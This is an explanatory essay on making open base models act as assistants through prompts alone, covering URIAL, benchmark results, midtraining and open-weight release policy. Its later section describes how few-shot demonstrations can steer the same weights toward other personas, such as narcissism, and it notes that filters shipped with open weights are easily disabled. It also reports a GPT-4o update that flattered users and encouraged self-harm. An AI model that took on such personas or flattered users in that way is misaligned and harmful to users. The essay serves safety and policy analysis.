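# Prompt-only alignment of open base models and what it means for releasing weights

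## Base models, assistants and open weights

Prompt-only alignment means getting a language model to act as a helpful and harmless assistant through its prompt, without changing the model itself. People apply it to base models, which developers have trained only to continue text. Anyone can download some of these models and run them privately. The practice therefore bears on the policy dispute over whether developers should publish such models and how much the usual safety training helps once they have.

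### Pretraining and the base model

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce whole pages. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network influences the others. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights.

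Pretraining sets the weights. The developer gathers an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the token that really did come next. For a text with tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_T$, and with $\theta$ standing for the weights, training lowers the quantity

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

This expression has no term for questions, answers, truth or harm. But predicting well requires a great deal of what people ordinarily call knowledge, since it is hard to predict the token after "The capital of France is" without knowing the capital. Pretraining produces a base model. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research for governments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

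A base model may not answer a question the way an assistant does. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" An assistant replies that it is Paris, while a base model might continue with "What is the capital of Germany? What is ..." According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), the likely reason is that the training data contains lists of questions. In a list like a quiz sheet, another question is a good continuation. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, report that base models also tend to repeat the question, add a lot of context around it, or give a rambling answer.

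The rambling answers show that the base model could already supply the fact. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a law on internet gambling and calendar trivia about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, responded to the same words with only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

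### How a base model becomes an assistant

Post-training is everything a developer does to the weights after pretraining. The classic recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI turned GPT-3 into an assistant model called InstructGPT.

OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a range of prompts and the developer trains the model to reproduce them. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write and judge answers, and the training set for this step held about 13,000 prompts. The model learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but developers usually leave the user's words out of the training loss so that the model learns to produce answers and not questions. The examples follow a fixed layout, called the chat template, in which special tokens mark where each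 message begins and ends. An assistant model stops after its answer because it has learned to produce the end token.

This part of the change can happen fast. In an exercise in Lambert's textbook, the reader fine-tunes a base model with a billion weights on a small set of human-written answers. At first the model rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and then stops. That little training cannot teach a model much about the world, so most of the change must be in the form of the output.

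Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes next, and it needs a way to score answers. OpenAI's contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues used the rankings to train a separate reward model. Such a model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$, and training fits the scores so that

$$P(\text{a person prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big),$$

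where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean even odds, and a wide gap means near certainty. The assistant-to-be then writes its own answers to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model one particular answer to imitate. Reinforcement learning also tells it which of its own answers to avoid. Developers now often let another language model do some of the judging, which goes by the name of AI feedback.

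The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times bigger. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that the procedure "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining and so had little room to teach anything new. That reasoning was strong in 2022 but has weakened since, because developers have added reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, which uses far more compute. Lambert puts post-training at about 5% of the total compute for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, and reports that post-training compute has grown dramatically since.

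Post-training also teaches models to refuse, which means declining a request, typically with an apology and perhaps a reason. Training a model to follow instructions does not by itself teach it to refuse, and the two aims can conflict. OpenAI warned in 2022 that a model trained to do as users ask might become easier to misuse, and that it would have to learn to refuse some instructions. Developers teach refusal with much the same methods they use for the assistant's other behaviour. They add questions that could lead to harmful answers to the training data, write refusals as the example answers, and reward refusals during reinforcement learning. This part of post-training is called safety fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues found signs of it when they compared base models with their assistant versions token by token, with "sorry" and "cannot" among the tokens whose probabilities post-training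 had frequently shifted.

Safety training need not teach a model to refuse outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the method OpenAI switched to for GPT-5, in which the reward rises with helpfulness and falls with the severity of any unsafe content, so the model can give a partial answer that nobody could use to do harm. Both behaviours come from training that a base model has not had. A base model can still refuse, since its pretraining text includes people turning down requests and, by now, many chatbot transcripts. But it does so when the preceding text makes a refusal likely, and there is no general reason for those cases to match the requests a developer would want it to decline.

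### Prompts, capability and disposition

The prompt is all the text that a model receives before it starts to write. A system prompt is an opening section of standing instructions, written by the developer or the operator of a service and normally hidden from the user. Lambert's example is an instruction to answer every message in the style of a pirate. An assistant model has learned from its chat template to treat this section differently from a user's message. A base model processes it as just the first part of a document, so anyone who wants an answer has to write a document in which an answer plausibly comes next.

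One way to do that is with demonstrations, which are example questions and answers in the prompt. If two solved questions come before the one about France, pairing Spain with Madrid and Japan with Tokyo, the obvious continuation becomes Paris. This is called in-context learning, which *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) defines as performing a new task "via inference alone", by conditioning on a few input-label pairs. Inference means running the model rather than training it, so the weights don't change, and the behaviour disappears when the demonstrations are removed. Researchers call prompts zero-shot, one-shot or few-shot depending on how many demonstrations they contain. Lin and colleagues made base models act as general assistants with a prompt called URIAL, which consists of a system prompt and as few as three demonstrations.

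We therefore need to distinguish a model's capabilities, which are what it can do under some prompt or after further training, from its dispositions, which are what it tends to do under a given prompt. Suppose a railway company gives an assistant model a system prompt that confines it to timetables, and the model declines when a passenger asks for the capital of France. Its disposition under that prompt is to refuse, but it has the capability to answer, as the company could confirm by deleting the system prompt. Similarly, the base model that responds to the question with more questions has the capability to answer it.

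Refusals are therefore dispositions, as is most of what makes an assistant pleasant to use. A single success shows that a model has a capability, unless the prompt contained the answer, but a failure may only show that the tester chose a poor prompt. Elicitation is the search for the prompt, sampling method or training that brings a capability out. The phrase "after some further training" makes the definition of capability loose, because with enough data and computing power a developer could train almost any large network to do almost anything. In practice, what matters is how much extra work it takes to reach a capability from a given set of weights.

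### Publishing the weights

A developer can let customers use a model without releasing its weights by offering access through an API (application programming interface). The customer's software sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. Anthropic offers its Claude models this way. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, still without giving them the weights.

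An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Prominent examples are Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot's Kimi. News reports often loosely call these models open source. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, reserves that term for releases that also include the training data and code, such as EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute's OLMo, so that outsiders can study how the model was made and repeat the process. Data and code matter a lot to science but less to someone who only wants to use the model or retrain it for another purpose, for which the weights are enough.

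Some open-weight models have permissive licences that allow nearly any use. Others come with conditions, such as a list of prohibited uses or a separate agreement for companies above a certain revenue. Lambert points out that courts have yet to test many of these terms, and a licence does not physically prevent anyone from breaking them.

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a company that hosts its own model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke a customer's access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. These controls all depend on requests passing through the company's machines, so they don't work on a downloaded copy running on someone else's machine. Whoever operates that machine also decides whether to run a content filter, which is normally a separate program that checks text going into or out of the model. The developer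 can publish a filter along with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially disable it.

Developers also can't recall open weights, which Casper and colleagues illustrate with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. Because OpenAI hosts the model, it was able to restore the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was getting more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual misusers, but copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere remain available. A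 repaired version helps only those who choose to install it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never undo the release.

However, the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the misuse risk at the frontier. People also value open weights because the developer doesn't control them. A hospital can keep patient data on its own computers, and outside researchers can examine a model's internals without asking permission.

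A developer that has trained both a base model and an assistant model can publish either, both or neither. Meta published both for Llama 2. The assistant's weights include safety fine-tuning, though this may offer little protection against people who can retrain the model. The base weights have no safety fine-tuning, which matters more if people can make a base model useful without post-training. Even in 2022, a prompt helped somewhat. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few demonstrations in its prompt 71% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Prompts and base models have both improved a good deal since then. If a prompt can make a base model act as an assistant, what did fine-tuning add, and what does publishing the base weights give people?

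## How a prompt makes a base model act as an assistant

In December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues) described how researchers at Anthropic had made an assistant from only a base model and a prompt. They wrote 14 conversations between a person and a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and placed them before the user's message. None of the conversations contained a refusal. The user's message then looked like the start of a fifteenth conversation, and the likely continuation was a reply from the same sort of assistant.

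Askell and colleagues used prompting as a simple baseline for judging more elaborate methods. They found that the benefits of modest interventions like this grew with model size, carried over to a variety of alignment tests and did not reduce the performance of large models. The growth with size would make sense if prompting relies on the model to infer what kind of document it is continuing, since larger models are better at that.

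A long prompt has a running cost. Lin and colleagues put a 14-example prompt that Anthropic used in 2022 at about 7,000 tokens, and these take up room in the context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can process at once. Askell and colleagues removed this cost with context distillation, which trains the prompt's effect into the weights. They kept the original model $p_0$ fixed, with the prompt $C$ in place, and trained a copy $p_\theta$ to make the same predictions about a text $X$ without the prompt. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

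$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(X)\big) = \sum_X p_0(X \mid C)\log p_0(X \mid C) - \sum_X p_0(X \mid C)\log p_\theta(X).$$

Only the last sum depends on $\theta$. Apart from the averaging, it is the pretraining loss with the prompted model's predictions in place of text that people wrote. The copy therefore learns to continue text as if the 14 conversations were always in its prompt.

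The result is no longer prompt-only alignment, because the weights have changed, but the prompt was still the only description of good behaviour used to produce it. The same 4,600 words can therefore serve as a temporary instruction or as training material, and it may not be possible to tell from a model's behaviour alone which way they were used.

### URIAL's system prompt and three demonstrations

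In December 2023 Lin and colleagues showed that a much shorter prompt would do. URIAL stands for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment", and the standard version has 1,011 tokens, or 671 words. The model reads them in this order:

1. A system prompt, adapted from one for Meta's Llama-2-chat. It opens by describing the document: a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, with queries under one heading and answers under another. It then describes the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest, calls for detailed answers in an engaging tone, rules out harmful content and allows the assistant to decline some controversial topics.
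2. Three demonstrations, which stay the same whatever the user wants to know. In one, somebody angry about stolen money wants to hurt a friend, and the answer declines, sympathises and recommends talking to someone or reporting the theft. Another concerns how a detective can obtain a confession without violating the suspect's rights. The last is a plain factual question about common types of renewable energy.
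3. The user's own query, under the same heading as the earlier ones, followed by an empty answer heading.

Lin and colleagues restyled the answers in the demonstrations to resemble those of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which people tend to like. A basic answer to the renewable energy question might be "Solar energy, wind energy" and a few more items. URIAL's version opens with a greeting and affirms the question, then gives a numbered list of topics, each followed by a colon and some details, and ends with a friendly closing. For a longer conversation, the software appends the earlier exchanges to the prompt as further examples.

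"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" compares URIAL with three other ways of prompting the same base models. The zero-shot version puts only the query in a template with headings. Ordinary in-context learning adds a few fixed demonstrations with plain answers. The retrieval method searches a collection of 800,000 instructions and answers for the ones most similar to the user's query and uses those as demonstrations. Retrieval seems like it should work best, since its examples cover the subject of the query. It also takes more computation, because a retrieved prompt has to be processed anew for every query, while URIAL's fixed text can be processed once and the result stored.

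### A small prompt and its continuation

Suppose a prompt begins with a sentence describing the document as a list of household questions with replies from a friendly and careful assistant. Under the heading "Question", someone asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth. The reply, under the heading "Answer", contains a greeting, a sentence restating the problem, two numbered steps labeled "Harden" and "Melt", and an offer of further help. Another pair in the same layout deals with a squeaky hinge. The prompt ends with a question about removing limescale from a kettle and an "Answer" heading with nothing under it.

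Given only the question about the kettle, the base model might continue with more questions, as on the quiz sheet about capital cities. In this prompt, however, an answer follows each earlier question. Both of those answers open with "Hello", so the model gives that token most of the probability. After the greeting, it is likely to write that limescale is a common nuisance, followed by the number 1, a label and a colon.

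The model then has to supply information that the prompt does not contain. The document doesn't mention vinegar or citric acid, so if the continuation recommends boiling diluted vinegar in the kettle and rinsing it well, that advice comes from the weights. The prompt accounts for the greeting, the list format and the fact that the model answers at all. Lin and colleagues report that the opening words "Thank you for asking! The" could be enough for a base model to produce a fluent answer, and that base and assistant models differ most in the first few tokens.

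After the offer of further help, a new "Question" heading comes next in the pattern. The base model hasn't been trained to stop there as an assistant would, so it will probably write the heading, invent a question and answer that too. The surrounding software has to detect the heading and cut the text there. The assistant the user experiences is therefore a base model, a document and a small program that hides most of the document.

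### The 1,000-instruction test

Lin and colleagues assembled 1,000 instructions from existing test sets. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary instructions for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. The other 200 were harmful requests or attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and ChatGPT scored the answers to these for safety. All scores run from 1 to 5. The following results are for Llama-2-7B, the smallest model in Meta's Llama 2 series.

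| Llama-2-7B with | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template, no demonstrations | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Plain demonstrations | 3.32 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Retrieved demonstrations | 3.98 | 2.17 | 3.72 |
| URIAL, three demonstrations | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| URIAL, eight demonstrations | 4.08 | 4.97 | 4.37 |
| Meta's own fine-tuning (Llama-2-7B-chat) | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |

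Retrieved demonstrations beat plain ones, but URIAL, which combines three fixed demonstrations in the right style with a system prompt, did better still. With URIAL, the base model scored higher than Meta's assistant on helpfulness. The assistant's overall lead comes almost entirely from safety, which accounts for 0.71 of the 0.79-point difference between their totals across the six scores.

Stronger base models closed that gap. Mistral-7B with URIAL averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for its developer's fine-tuned version, and scored higher on all six aspects. Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74 with URIAL and 4.67 after Meta's fine-tuning, while the versions of GPT-4 available at the time got about 4.8. In a few cases fine-tuning seemed to have made the model worse. Llama-2-70B-chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, and the fine-tuned Mistral wrongly said that Facebook had not changed its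 corporate name, while the base model with URIAL answered correctly.

Llama-2-70B did not need an example of a refusal to score well on safety. One of URIAL's three demonstrations is a refusal, which the model could have copied, so Lin and colleagues also tested the system prompt with only the renewable energy demonstration. With this description of a responsible assistant and one polite answer about solar panels, the model scored 4.88 for safety, compared with 1.50 with the bare template and 4.96 with all three demonstrations. This fits with Anthropic's earlier prompt, which had no refusals either. Llama-2-7B needed more help, and reached 4.97 only with eight demonstrations, including an extra one on safety.

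The averages may also be a poor measure of usefulness. Clarity and engagement depend heavily on presentation, and Lin and colleagues wrote the demonstrations to resemble ChatGPT's answers, then had a GPT model grade the results. When they checked the grading, human annotators approved 94.1% of a sample of GPT-4's explanations, and people's choices between pairs of answers agreed with the GPT-based verdicts 87.8% of the time. The comparison is therefore a credible measure of which answers people like at first sight. It is weaker evidence about mathematics and code, where the open models they tested, with or without URIAL, remained well behind OpenAI's. Lin and colleagues thought that these subjects, and interactive agents, might still need fine-tuning.

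### The replication on MT-Bench

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more base models, including the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI made available to the researchers. They used MT-Bench, a standard test in which each question has a follow-up and GPT-4 scores both answers from 1 to 10. Only 8% of Lin and colleagues' instructions came from MT-Bench.

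| Model | First turn: URIAL / fine-tuned | Second turn: URIAL / fine-tuned | Average: URIAL / fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 / 8.78 | 7.14 / 8.25 | 7.71 / 8.52 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 | 6.40 / 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 | 6.50 / 8.99 |

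The prompt beat fine-tuning on the first turn only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in the original paper. Their claim that a prompt can match fine-tuning therefore held for the models they based it on, but mostly failed for others.

Prompted scores improved surprisingly little from one generation to the next. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the 70B model's first-turn score rose by 0.10 with URIAL and by 1.59 with Meta's fine-tuning. Llama 3 was a considerably better base model, so either Meta's post-training had improved a great deal or three demonstrations from 2023 were no longer good enough to bring out what the base model could do. These scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but some later experiments suggest it was the prompt, since better demonstrations raised the scores.

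#### Weak second turns

Most of the shortfall is in the answers to follow-up questions. GPT-4 base with URIAL trailed the fine-tuned GPT-4 by 1.00 on the first turn and 3.99 on the second. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the second-turn gap arose because all of URIAL's demonstrations end after one answer. The prompt is therefore a list of unrelated exchanges, and a base model may treat the next query as unrelated to the last answer too. Consistent with this, adding more single-turn demonstrations lowered the second-turn scores, in some cases below the scores with no demonstrations.

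Extending the demonstrations to two turns, with follow-up questions and answers written by GPT-4o, raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more two-turn examples, with a line of text to separate them from the originals, raised it to 6.71. Meta's fine-tuned version scored 7.73, so the better prompt closed a bit more than half of the gap between the original prompt and fine-tuning. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, it closed a bit less than half.

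Much of the weakness therefore came from a flaw in one prompt, not a limit on base models. However, these experiments stop at the second turn. In a thirty-turn conversation, the model's own earlier answers would make up most of the text it was continuing. Those answers might help it keep acting as an assistant, or small lapses might accumulate until the model continued them instead.

#### Decoding settings

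Some of URIAL's success came from outside the prompt. A model gives every possible next token a score $z_i$, and decoding is how the software gets from these scores to a choice. It usually turns them into probabilities with

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. A high temperature spreads the probability over more tokens. As $T$ approaches 0, all of it goes to the top-scoring token. Lin and colleagues had used a temperature of 0, together with a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. This is useful for base models because they tend to repeat themselves.

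With these settings and no demonstrations, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.52 on the first turn of MT-Bench. URIAL's demonstrations raised this to 6.99, and the developer's fine-tuned version scored 8.06. Higher temperatures hurt the unprompted base model most. With URIAL, performance clearly dropped only at a temperature of 1 with no other restriction on token choice, while the fine-tuned model performed about the same across the settings.

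A base model gives some probability to continuations that don't answer the question. If each sampled token had a 1% chance of leading away from a proper answer, only about 13% of 200-token responses would be proper answers to the end, since $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$. Always choosing the most likely token avoids this. Fine-tuning makes the unwanted continuations less likely, so the software can sample more freely. If a base model produces nonsense at an assistant's usual settings, the settings may be the cause.

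#### Mismatched answers

Min and colleagues found that in-context learning on classification and multiple-choice tasks works nearly as well when the demonstrations carry random labels. Apparently the model could already do the task, and the demonstrations mainly showed it the kind of input and the possible outputs. Zhao and colleagues later tested whether this also held for open-ended questions by altering URIAL's demonstrations. The table gives first-turn scores.

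| Demonstrations | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions with their correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Questions with an answer to a different question of the same type | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Questions with each other's answers | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Questions with an answer to another type of question | 4.13 | 3.73 |

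Removing the questions from the demonstrations made almost no difference, which suggests that the useful part is the style of the answers. But pairing questions with the wrong answers was worse than giving no demonstrations, or at best no better. In a document where each answer fails to address the question above it, a good continuation is another irrelevant answer, and more examples establish that pattern more firmly. With six demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 when the answers matched their questions and 2.13, near the bottom of the scale, when the answers were shifted by one place.

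So a base model follows both the tone of its prompt and the relation between question and answer. This fits the view of prompting as writing a document for the model to continue, but fits poorly with the idea that demonstrations merely switch on a stored assistant.

#### The plateau

By 2024, context windows were long enough to test whether a few hundred demonstrations, rather than three, could work as well as fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues prompted Mistral-7B-v0.2 with up to about 50 demonstrations and Llama-3.1-8B with up to more than 200, all taken from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality instructions and answers. First-turn scores rose with the first 10 to 20 demonstrations and levelled off by about 30. Llama-3.1-8B got slightly worse beyond 100.

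Choosing examples by search worked better than just adding more. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth demonstration, kept the best, and repeated the search for a fifth and sixth. Adding the fourth raised Llama-3.1-8B's MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61, and adding all three raised it to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for Meta's instruction-tuned version. Because they chose the examples by MT-Bench score, some of that gain may be specific to the test. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, the same six demonstrations raised the rate only from 7.28% to 8.19%.

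They also fine-tuned the two base models on the same examples, which separates the effect of the data from the effect of changing the weights. On the first turn, prompting and fine-tuning worked about equally well for Mistral up to 50 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match the best prompted result. On the second turn, fine-tuning was clearly better, and it kept improving with more data even though every example had only one turn. Training on single answers seems to shift a model towards being an assistant in general, while putting the same answers in a prompt seems to shift it towards writing more entries like those in the list.

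### Tests on newer base models

Both papers concern models that are now old, and prompts can affect newer ones quite differently. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 mathematics questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each output tried to answer the question or just continued the text. Base models from the Llama and DeepSeek families answered more often when a template presented the question as part of a conversation between a user and an assistant. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every question with no template.

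For the Qwen2.5 models specialised in mathematics, prompting did harm. The following figures are average percentages of correct answers over five mathematics tests.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Alibaba's own chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four demonstrations | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| The template of DeepSeek's R1-Zero | 7.9 | 0.0 |

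The larger model got almost nothing right with DeepSeek's template, but more than a third right with no template. Alibaba had included question-and-answer data from a chat model in pretraining, and Liu and colleagues hypothesise that this data joined each question directly to its answer. The model would then have been trained on many documents that began with a bare question, and adding demonstrations would make the text less like them. DeepSeek-V3-Base, by contrast, answered bare questions least often, and Liu and colleagues call it "a nearly pure base model".

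Agent tasks are harder to test. An agent receives a goal, issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, often for dozens of steps. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) assumes, without testing it, that running base models through such tasks from start to finish is infeasible because they struggle with complex instructions and many turns. It instead splits successful attempts at programming and research tasks into steps. The base model sees an attempt up to some point, usually preceded by three examples of the question format, and has to choose the best plan or write the next command.

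Recent base models have mixed results on these questions. DeepSeek-V3.1's base model picked the right plan for setting up a piece of software 90% of the time, but it reproduced the next setup command exactly only 42% of the time. On bug-fixing tasks, none of the 14 models got the next command exactly right in much more than 30% of cases. Exact matching is strict, since a different command might have worked just as well. But errors can build up over a long task, so a model that does well on single steps may not be a usable agent.

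Qin and colleagues also found that the base models' scores correlate strongly with how well their assistant versions fix real software bugs, so part of the skill is evidently in place before post-training. But pretraining data is no longer just web text. Models of similar size differ widely (Qwen3-4B scored 59% higher than SmolLM3-3B on the programming questions), and Qin and colleagues think the main reason is whether the developers had tuned the pretraining data for agent tasks.

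### How "base" newer base models are

Lin and colleagues could describe Llama 2 and Mistral-7B as models without any tuning on instruction data, but that description fits fewer base models now. Many developers end pretraining with midtraining, a stage that trains the model on a smaller and more carefully chosen mix of text, and release the result as the base model. This mix often contains the same material used in post-training.

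The Allen Institute's models show this in detail because the institute publishes its data. The midtraining collection for OLMo 2 included 17.0 billion tokens from FLAN, a large set of language tasks written as instructions with answers, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). *Olmo 3* (2025) lists a midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens for the successor model, with 5.0% from FLAN and 1.1% from the supervised fine-tuning data for Tülu 3, the assistant that answered the question about the president in 2006. About 7% more is synthetic reasoning, including traces from Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ. So Olmo 3 Base was trained on over a billion tokens that the institute had collected to turn a base model into an assistant.

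The American company Arcee AI claims in *Trinity Large*, a post announcing a model with 400 billion weights, that "most 'base' releases have some instruction data baked in". The company released two base versions of the model. Trinity-Large-Base went through the full training run of 17 trillion tokens. According to Arcee AI's documentation, TrueBase is a copy of the weights from 10 trillion tokens into the same run, before the final reduction of the learning rate, and was trained without instruction data.

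Even TrueBase probably reflects more than what people wrote on the web. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes about 6.5 trillion tokens of synthetic web text in the pool from which the training data came. Another model had produced this text by rewriting real pages, for instance as question-and-answer pairs or in a more instructive tone. The report gives all phases of pretraining the same basic mixture, with more mathematics and code later on, so TrueBase was very likely trained on a good deal of this text. It isn't instruction data in Arcee's sense, but training on it makes a model more likely to follow a question with an answer. Ordinary web text increasingly has the same effect, because people post their conversations with chatbots.

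"Base" has thus become a matter of degree, which makes it harder to infer from prompting results what a model learned in pretraining. When URIAL made Llama-2-70B behave like an assistant, the behaviour probably came from the model's general ability to continue a described document. When a 2025 base model does the same with a weaker prompt or none, it may be using assistant data from midtraining. Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B did respectably with no demonstrations in Zhao and colleagues' results, which could be an early sign of this change, but these scores cannot be compared directly with Llama 2's poor zero-shot scores because the test and scale were different.

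A more direct test would be to run the same short prompt on Arcee's TrueBase and Trinity-Large-Base releases and see how much more the later version behaves like an assistant. The comparison would be imperfect because the later version was also trained on 7 trillion more tokens. The source of the behaviour hardly matters to somebody who only wants to use the weights, since any ease of prompting that midtraining has added is already in them.

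## Whether demonstrations can steer the same weights elsewhere

A prompt like URIAL makes a base model answer as a polite assistant. Different demonstrations in front of the same weights might make it answer as somebody else, and a short argument suggests that they would:

1. Demonstrations work by indicating what kind of text is under way.
2. Pretraining text contains many kinds of speaker, and a base model learns to continue all of them.
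3. So if one prompt can select a helpful assistant, other prompts can select other speakers.

"Symmetry argument" is a fair name for this, because nothing in it is specific to good behaviour. Its premises support the claim that prompting can elicit other speakers, but not the stronger claim that every speaker is as easy to elicit as the assistant, because they don't cover how much prompting each one takes. The evidence supports the first claim fairly well and mostly goes against the second.

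### In-context learning as inference about a hidden concept

The premise about demonstrations has a mathematical version. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, begin with a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the most probability to "Polish", although OpenAI never explicitly trained it to learn from lists of examples. Their explanation is that ordinary documents have something running through them, such as a topic or a format, which they call a concept. Nobody labels the concept, so a model can predict the later sentences of a document well only by inferring it from the earlier ones. A prompt full of examples provides the same kind of evidence, in this case that nationalities follow names. In symbols,

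$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept}).$$

The prediction is an average of the predictions under each concept, weighted by how probable that concept is given the prompt. With enough examples, one concept has nearly all the weight.

Suppose, in a toy case, that only patient advisers and sarcastic forum regulars answer questions about household repairs. Advisers give kind answers 80% of the time and regulars 10% of the time, and all their other answers are sarcastic. Regulars are four times as common in the pretraining text, so before any demonstrations the odds that the speaker is an adviser are 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule, each demonstration of a kind answer multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.1, or 8, and each demonstration of a sarcastic answer multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, which divides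 them by 4.5.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Odds, adviser to regular | Chance that the speaker is an adviser | Chance that the next answer is kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% | 24% |
| One kind | 2 to 1 | 67% | 57% |
| Two kind | 16 to 1 | 94% | 76% |
| Three kind | 128 to 1 | 99% | 79% |
| Three sarcastic | 1 to 365 | 0.3% | 10% |

The same starting point can lead to either speaker, depending on the examples. The two directions differ because the starting odds favour one speaker and a kind answer is stronger evidence than a sarcastic one. If further training moved the starting odds to 1,000 to 1 in favour of the adviser, the first few sarcastic demonstrations would change the behaviour little, and the next few would flip it. The probability that the speaker is still an adviser would be 92% after three demonstrations, 71% after four, 35% after five and 11% after six.

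Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found curves of this shape in real assistant models. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 exchanges in which the speaker answered yes or no to statements in keeping with a personality, such as narcissism or moral nihilism. They then measured the probability that the model would answer a new statement the same way. It changed slowly at first, rose steeply and levelled off. Their formula adds the evidence to the starting odds on a logarithmic scale,

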